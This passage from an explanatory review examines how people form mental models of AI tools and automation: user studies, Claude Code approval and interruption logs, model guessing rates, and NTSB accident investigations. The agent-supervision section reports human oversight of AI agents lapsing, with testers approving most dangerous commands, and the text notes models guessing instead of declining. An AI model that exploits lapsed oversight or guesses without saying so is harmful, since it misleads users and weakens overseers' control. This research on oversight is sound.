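The functional group also had more native English speakers (16 of 24) than the structural group (10 of 24). Rismani and colleagues found no significant effect of native language on accepting flawed suggestions, although the sample may have been too small to detect one. The imbalance is a bigger problem for the Grammarly results, because Grammarly also counts mistakes in the sentences participants wrote themselves.

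The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which was several generations old by the time the study appeared, but the type of error matters more than the model's age. A careful reader can spot a misspelling without outside knowledge, while a current assistant's typical error is a well-written sentence that is false. Structural knowledge might be more useful for catching false statements, though the experiment didn't test this. A user who knows that the model produces likely text without looking anything up, for example, has a reason to check names and dates.

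Despite these problems, the study does not support the idea that understanding how an assistant works makes people check it better. If the effect were large, a study of 48 people should have shown at least a tendency in that direction.

### Errors on easy and hard tasks

People often say AI has a "jagged frontier", meaning that it can fail at things people find easy and succeed at things they find hard. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected this pattern to put people off. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

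Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. Each success earned 50 cents. A random draw set the tool's price, and participants paid it only if their bid was at least as high, so it was in their interest to bid what they thought the tool was worth.

| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected reward at that failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
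| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More failures led to lower bids, but the bids fell by only 22% between the top and bottom rows, while the expected reward fell by 44%. Participants had to write their own descriptions for the new diagrams, and doubts about doing so may explain why all the bids were low, but they don't explain why the bids varied so little. People may have relied partly on what they already thought about AI, which is reasonable after only ten examples.

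Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a small difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). To explain this, Anthis and colleagues distinguish between whether the frontier of a system's abilities matches what users expect and how clearly users can see that frontier. For example, a calculator is excellent at arithmetic and incapable of conversation, but this doesn't trouble people because they know what it can and can't do.

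Both frontiers in this experiment were easy to see because the failures depended on a single visible property and the diagrams appeared roughly in order of complexity. In Bansal's terms, the boundaries were simple and consistent. People may be quite comfortable with a strange boundary that they can describe in a sentence, but much less so with one that they can't. Anthis and colleagues propose that future experiments vary how easy the pattern is to learn. Average bids also can't show whether participants knew which diagrams to avoid.

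### Delegation in a quiz tournament

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz tournament in which players had much better conditions for learning. The 23 players were experienced competitors who played 24 games alongside AI teammates and soon found out whether each answer was right. Before each round, teams picked two teammates from a pool of 16 AI agents with uninformative nicknames. The agents' accuracy on the tournament's questions ranged from 30% to 80%.

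In one part of the game, a moderator read out clues that got easier, and any player or AI could interrupt with an answer. A team that interrupted with a wrong answer lost points and its chance to answer. Teams could therefore "mute" an AI, which stopped it from interrupting for the rest of the game. One team did so immediately after its AI interrupted a few words into a description of a large-headed man in a colourful top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, when the correct answer was Christ.

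Muting the AI helped eight of the nine teams. Together, the teams gained 79% of the points they could have gained from muting with perfect foresight. But they muted at the ideal moment only 9% of the time, too late 73% of the time, and too early 18% of the time. Much of the lateness was unavoidable, since a team that knows nothing about an AI has to see it fail before it has a reason to mute it. When teams muted too early, they did so about ten questions too soon on average, and lost whatever the AI would have contributed.

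In the other part, each team agreed on an initial answer, saw the answers of its two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time and a randomly chosen AI teammate's answers were right 59.4% of the time, but the final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Teams switched from a correct answer to a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right. They missed a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped.

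These players were very good at judging when to rely on AI, with one exception. When a team's answer was wrong and one AI gave the same answer, the agreement looked like confirmation, and the team failed to switch to the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Confidence scores were little help in choosing between answers, since teams that relied on them were right 52.3% of the time. Players also tended to favour explanations that quoted the question or used similar wording. Correct interpretation of the question and coherent reasoning were better signs that an answer was right.

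Teams seemed to learn as the tournament went on. When their two AI teammates disagreed, the teams picked the correct one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. Some of this improvement may have come from other changes, because later rounds had different questions, teams could choose different AI agents, and weaker teams did not reach the knockout games at the end. The result is still encouraging evidence that people can learn a particular AI's strengths when they know the subject and see the right answer every time. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar medical condition does not know the subject and is not shown the right answer.

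### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks as well as giving advice. It may edit files, run commands or book flights, so the user has to judge a series of actions. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used agents for six simulated everyday tasks, including booking a flight and making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied whether users took part in each stage.

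Taking part let users correct bad plans and mistakes in execution, which could improve the results, though in some tasks users made the plan worse. Taking part did not align their trust with whether the agent had got the task right. He and colleagues think plausible plans may have misled people into trusting agents that were wrong. If bad plans look as plausible as good ones, reading a plan is a weak test of an agent.

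Experiments like these last an hour or two. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with autonomous agents and found that few examined how such teams improve over the long term. Usage logs cover longer periods, and Anthropic has published some for Claude Code, its agent for programmers.

As programmers gain experience with an AI agent, they approve fewer of its actions individually. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent carry out every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. According to the text of Anthropic's study in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with around ten sessions interrupt in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. The drop in individual approvals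 therefore does not by itself show growing complacency.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when needed. That would be a sensible response to learning where the agent goes wrong. However, users who have switched approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead, so interruptions could rise even if people were paying no more attention. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, and people for whom the agent often failed may have stopped using it before gaining much experience. The logs don't record what users expected to fail, or whether they interrupted at the right moments.

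Other data from the company suggest that approving actions one by one is not very careful supervision either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most of the actions are safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show over-reliance. The company also tested how paid testers responded to one clearly dangerous request placed among routine ones. They refused about 17% of the dangerous requests early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

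Falling attention is a likelier explanation than lost knowledge, because the testers can hardly have forgotten within one session which commands are dangerous. It also matches the laboratory finding that people check less when reliable automation competes with other work. The result calls for caution because Anthropic was arguing for replacing these approvals with an automatic check, the testers were not working on their own projects, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking fastest from the start. But even by the early figure, testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands.

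### Moving to another model

People also switch AI systems, and what they learned from the old one may not hold for the new one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess instead of declining to answer when they don't know a fact. In the firm's September 2026 standings, the lowest rate was 1% and the next lowest was 12%.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 factual questions correctly. On the remaining 40, one model guesses 60% of the time and the other guesses 5% of the time.

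| Guessing rate | Correct answers | Wrong guesses | No answer | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 24 | 16 | 29% |
| 5% | 60 | 2 | 38 | 3% |

The two models have equal knowledge, but a user should treat their answers very differently. Assuming that any answer is probably right works very well with the model that seldom guesses, but a user who assumes the same of the other model will accept a wrong answer more than a quarter of the time.

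The guessing rate is only part of an error boundary, and a model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly. A model that never answered would have a guessing rate of zero. In the Artificial Analysis standings, the model with the 1% rate was a small one, MiniCPM5-1B, while Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 67%.

The user who has switched models could discover the difference quickly. If 29% of the new model's answers are wrong, she has about a 97% chance of finding at least one error by checking ten. But she may have stopped checking because her old model rarely guessed, and the new model's wrong answers look like its right ones.

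## What accident investigations show

Unlike experimenters, who stage a failure and watch who catches it, accident investigators start from a failure that nobody caught in time and work back to what the operator believed. If accidents follow from wrong mental models, investigators should find that the operators held false beliefs about their automation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, has investigated one well-known accident that fits this idea and another that fits it poorly.

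### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The captain at the controls was moving from the Airbus A320 to the 777 and had 33 hours on it, according to *Asiana 214*, an article in the aviation trade publication AIN. The instructor beside him had 3,200 hours on the 777.

The pilot expected the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, to maintain the aircraft's speed. FlightGlobal reported that he told investigators he was "astonished" that it did not. The autothrottle was in HOLD, a mode that does not control speed. Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident, explains that pilots of older models had to disengage the autothrottle to change thrust temporarily. With HOLD, the autothrottle senses that the pilot is moving the thrust levers and gives way.

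The pilot triggered HOLD without meaning to. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) gives the sequence:

| Point in the approach | What happened | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft too high | The pilot chose an autopilot mode, "flight level change", to descend faster, but the aircraft began to climb towards a higher selected altitude | The climb |
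| Moments later | He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle in HOLD | The change of mode, which nobody in the cockpit noted |
| 500 feet | Speed fell to the correct 137 knots and kept falling | Levers still at idle; descent at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700 |
| Below 500 feet | The aircraft sank below the proper path | Lights beside the runway showed three reds, then four |
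| About 200 feet | The crew realised they were low and slow | |
| Below 100 feet | They tried to climb away, too late | |

At 500 feet, the aircraft was about 25 seconds from the ground at its rate of descent. A quick look at the airspeed would have reassured the pilot, because it was exactly what he expected. He could have detected the problem only from the trend in speed, the position of the levers or the rate of descent.

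The NTSB concluded that the Asiana pilot's "faulty mental model of the airplane's automation logic" led him to switch off automatic speed control by accident. He misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle work together in flight level change mode, what happens when a pilot overrides the autothrottle, and when the autothrottle engages by itself. The board partly blamed Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training for not explaining this logic adequately, and called for a simpler design as well as better training.

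His mistake was natural. NASA warned pilots in a safety bulletin that some autothrottles "wake up" in every mode to maintain a selected or minimum speed, while others do not. Board member Robert Sumwalt said one Asiana instructor knew of at least three other cases in which the 777's autothrottle logic had confused pilots. Sumwalt also said other airlines had told him that HOLD was not well understood. Cox replied that Boeing had used the same logic on its widebody aircraft since the early 1980s, AIN reported. Both could be right, because pilots who rarely need a rule can misunderstand it for decades without having an accident.

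The pilot's wrong mental model was not enough by itself to cause the crash of Asiana flight 214. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of turning off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then turning one back on. On flight 214, the two switches were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have changed to a mode that held the speed at 137 knots, and the pilot might have landed safely despite his wrong mental model.

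The NTSB also blamed the crew's handling of the descent, their monitoring of airspeed and their delay in abandoning the landing, and listed fatigue as a contributing factor. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, this was the pilot's first visual approach in a real 777 without a glideslope, and he felt stressed about it. Some of the board's remedies would therefore help a pilot whatever he believed about HOLD. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to Asiana, the board asked for more manual flying and for guidance telling pilots to turn off both flight directors when they are not following them on a visual approach.

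### Where a crew's belief and the aircraft's state diverge

The pilot was wrong about how the autothrottle worked and also about what it was doing at the time. Silva and Hansman (2016), in *Divergence Between the Human State Assumption and Actual Aircraft System State*, focus on mistaken beliefs about what a system is doing. They define divergence as a difference between a system's actual state and the state its operator assumes it is in, large enough to affect the outcome. They use a model of how people process information to look for its causes in eleven accidents involving mode confusion. Eight involved autothrottles. In the other three, confusion about other automation ended with the crew flying a controllable aircraft into the ground.

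This approach is useful because a poor display, inattention and misunderstanding can all produce the same false belief. On flight 214, nobody noticed HOLD, and the pilot flying did not understand it. Understanding the autothrottle's logic would probably have helped him more than a more noticeable display, because he could then have worked out from his own movement of the levers that the autothrottle had stopped controlling speed. If he had seen HOLD without understanding it, he might have thought the autothrottle was holding his speed.

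The eleven cases can't show how often mode confusion causes accidents, because Silva and Hansman chose accidents in which it had occurred.

### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot on a highway in Mountain View, California, steered into the gore, the paved wedge between the through lanes and a left-hand exit ramp. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died.

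The driver apparently knew that the car might do this. According to NTSB documents quoted by the Antigua Observer, his family told investigators that the Tesla had often steered left towards the gore at that place and that he had to take over to stay in his lane. He had told his wife and brother about the problem and had once tried to show it to his family as they drove past.

The car's records support the relatives' recollections, which might otherwise be unreliable, especially since the family was suing over the crash. Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020) states that the driver had corrected the steering there on earlier trips. GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* describes one such trip on 27 February, when Autopilot turned the wheel 6 degrees towards the gore. Two seconds later, the wheel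 turned back the other way with the driver's hands on it.

It is less certain that he reported the fault to Tesla. His family said he had told a service technician, but Palo Alto Online's *New documents show man killed in fiery Tesla crash reported problems* (2020) reports that maintenance records from two weeks before the crash mention a navigation problem, and that the service adviser did not recall hearing about the gore.

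Graham (2023), in *Is Automated Driving Part of a Safe System Approach?*, a presentation by a member of the NTSB, gives the final seconds:

| Time to impact | Distance to the barrier | What the car was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 seconds | 748 feet | Following another vehicle at 64 mph |
| 5.9 seconds | 560 feet | Steering 5.6 degrees left; no hands detected on the wheel |
| 3.9 seconds | 375 feet | No vehicle detected ahead; beginning to accelerate from 62 mph |
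| 0 | 0 | Hitting the barrier at 70.8 mph |

A correction as quick as the one on 27 February would have left almost four seconds to spare. But the driver neither braked nor steered, and phone data showed that the game *Three Kingdoms* was active at the time.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the probable cause was that Autopilot steered into the gore (the area between diverging lanes) because of its limitations, and the driver did not respond because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too much on Autopilot. The board added that the car's ineffective monitoring of his engagement made it easier for him to become complacent and inattentive. Autopilot had been on for nearly 19 minutes, and Graham lists only two visual warnings and one audible one.

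The driver very probably could have predicted the failure from what he knew, but he did not use that knowledge. He knew where the car went wrong, which way it would steer and how to stop it. Few participants in the driving experiments had such specific knowledge, and he had learned it from experience rather than from a leaflet. The Swedish test drivers who crashed despite instruction were looking at the object, while he was probably looking at his phone.

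His expectations that morning are harder to establish. He may have been too absorbed in the game to notice he was near the gore, or he may have known where he was and thought the fault unlikely to occur that day. GlobalSpec mentions only one similar event in the 15 days of driving data that investigators reviewed, so the car may usually have passed the gore without trouble. Either way, telling him again that Autopilot could steer into the gore would probably have done little good, but an alarm that made him look up might have saved him.

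### A limit missing from the manual

A more recent crash falls somewhere between these two. On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, using BlueCruise, a partially automated system that allows hands-free driving. The Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

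The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) attributes the driver's failure to respond to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and attributes that distraction to over-reliance on BlueCruise. He had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds. In the last five, he looked at the road three times, for a total of one second. The car had sounded two alerts in the half minute before the crash because he had looked away for too long. But any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds reset the monitoring system's five-second timer, so the system classed him as attentive until the crash.

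The board never interviewed him. It judged that he was familiar with BlueCruise because he had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and shown knowledge of the system when he spoke to Ford. It treated his understanding of the system's "functionality and limitations" as one of the signs that his inattention came from over-reliance and complacency.

This is weaker evidence of an accurate mental model than the Mountain View driver's complaints. Above 65 mph, the Ford's ACC does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, and the owner's manual does not mention this. According to the manual, automatic emergency braking, a separate system, can detect stationary vehicles at any speed up to the car's maximum, although darkness and other conditions can impair detection. The driver could therefore have read the whole manual and still believed that his car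 would probably brake for the Honda.

The driver had good reason to know that he had to watch the road, since this was in the manual and he had just had two reminders from the car. Knowing about the 65 mph threshold might have made him more reluctant to study the navigation screen, but the investigation doesn't show whether it would have.

### Inferring beliefs after an accident

Investigators have to reconstruct a person's mental model from statements, recordings and habits. The Asiana pilot survived and described what he had expected, but only after learning that he was wrong. Evidence of the Mountain View driver's beliefs comes from other people's memories and the car's data. In both cases, investigators infer what the person believed in the last few seconds from what he knew at other times.

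Investigators can also infer over-reliance from the same behaviour they use it to explain. The NTSB defines over-reliance as using automation without monitoring it properly, or in situations it is not designed for. By that definition, the San Antonio driver over-relied on BlueCruise, but that does not explain why he looked away, since drivers without any automation also look at navigation screens for too long. The same NTSB report covers another BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia, whose driver had an estimated blood alcohol level around twice the legal limit and was probably using her phone. The board had no information about how well she knew the system, but still attributed her distraction partly to over-reliance.

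Hindsight makes warning signs look more obvious than they were. AIN (2014) reported that after the flight 214 crash, Boeing pointed to "numerous cues" that had alerted the crew, while Asiana argued that the low-speed alert came too late for them to recover. An investigator who knows that the speed was falling can pick out that cue from everything else the pilots had to watch. Expectations also affect what people notice. In an experiment the NTSB cites in its Ford report, only 1% of the road scenes contained a hazard, and viewers given a brief look at each scene missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time.

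One way to guard against hindsight bias is to find someone who faced the same situation and coped. In San Antonio, a woman driving ahead of the Ford saw the Honda and changed lanes just in time. Her experience is better evidence than a calculation of sight lines that an attentive driver could have avoided the Honda. But she was controlling her own speed in a car without cruise control, so her success doesn't show how well an attentive BlueCruise user would have done.

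The biggest gap is the missing successes. Suppose investigators examine ten similar accidents and find that eight of the crews had the same false belief. Whether the belief is dangerous depends on how common it is among all crews flying the aircraft:

| Share of all crews with the false belief | Their accident risk compared with other crews |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36 times as high |
| 30% | 9 times as high |
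| 80% | The same |

Accident reports give the eight-out-of-ten figure, but not the share among all crews. For HOLD, what Sumwalt heard from other airlines suggests that this share may have been large. The flight 214 investigation is still good evidence that the false belief contributed to that accident, because investigators could trace how it led the pilot to disable speed control. But the investigation can't show how often pilots with the same belief notice their speed falling and add power.

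The NTSB thinks crashes involving partially automated driving are probably underreported. US rules require manufacturers to report some of these crashes, but Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an internet forum. Tesla had filed 2,439 reports by the end of 2025, about 85% of the total. The NTSB suspects that much of the difference between Tesla and other manufacturers arises because Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically.

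Investigators almost never see successful corrections. The NTSB examined the Mountain View driver's correction on 27 February only because he died at the same place 24 days later. To learn how much his knowledge of the fault had protected him, researchers would need records from other drivers who used Autopilot there, including how many knew about the fault and how quickly each steered away.
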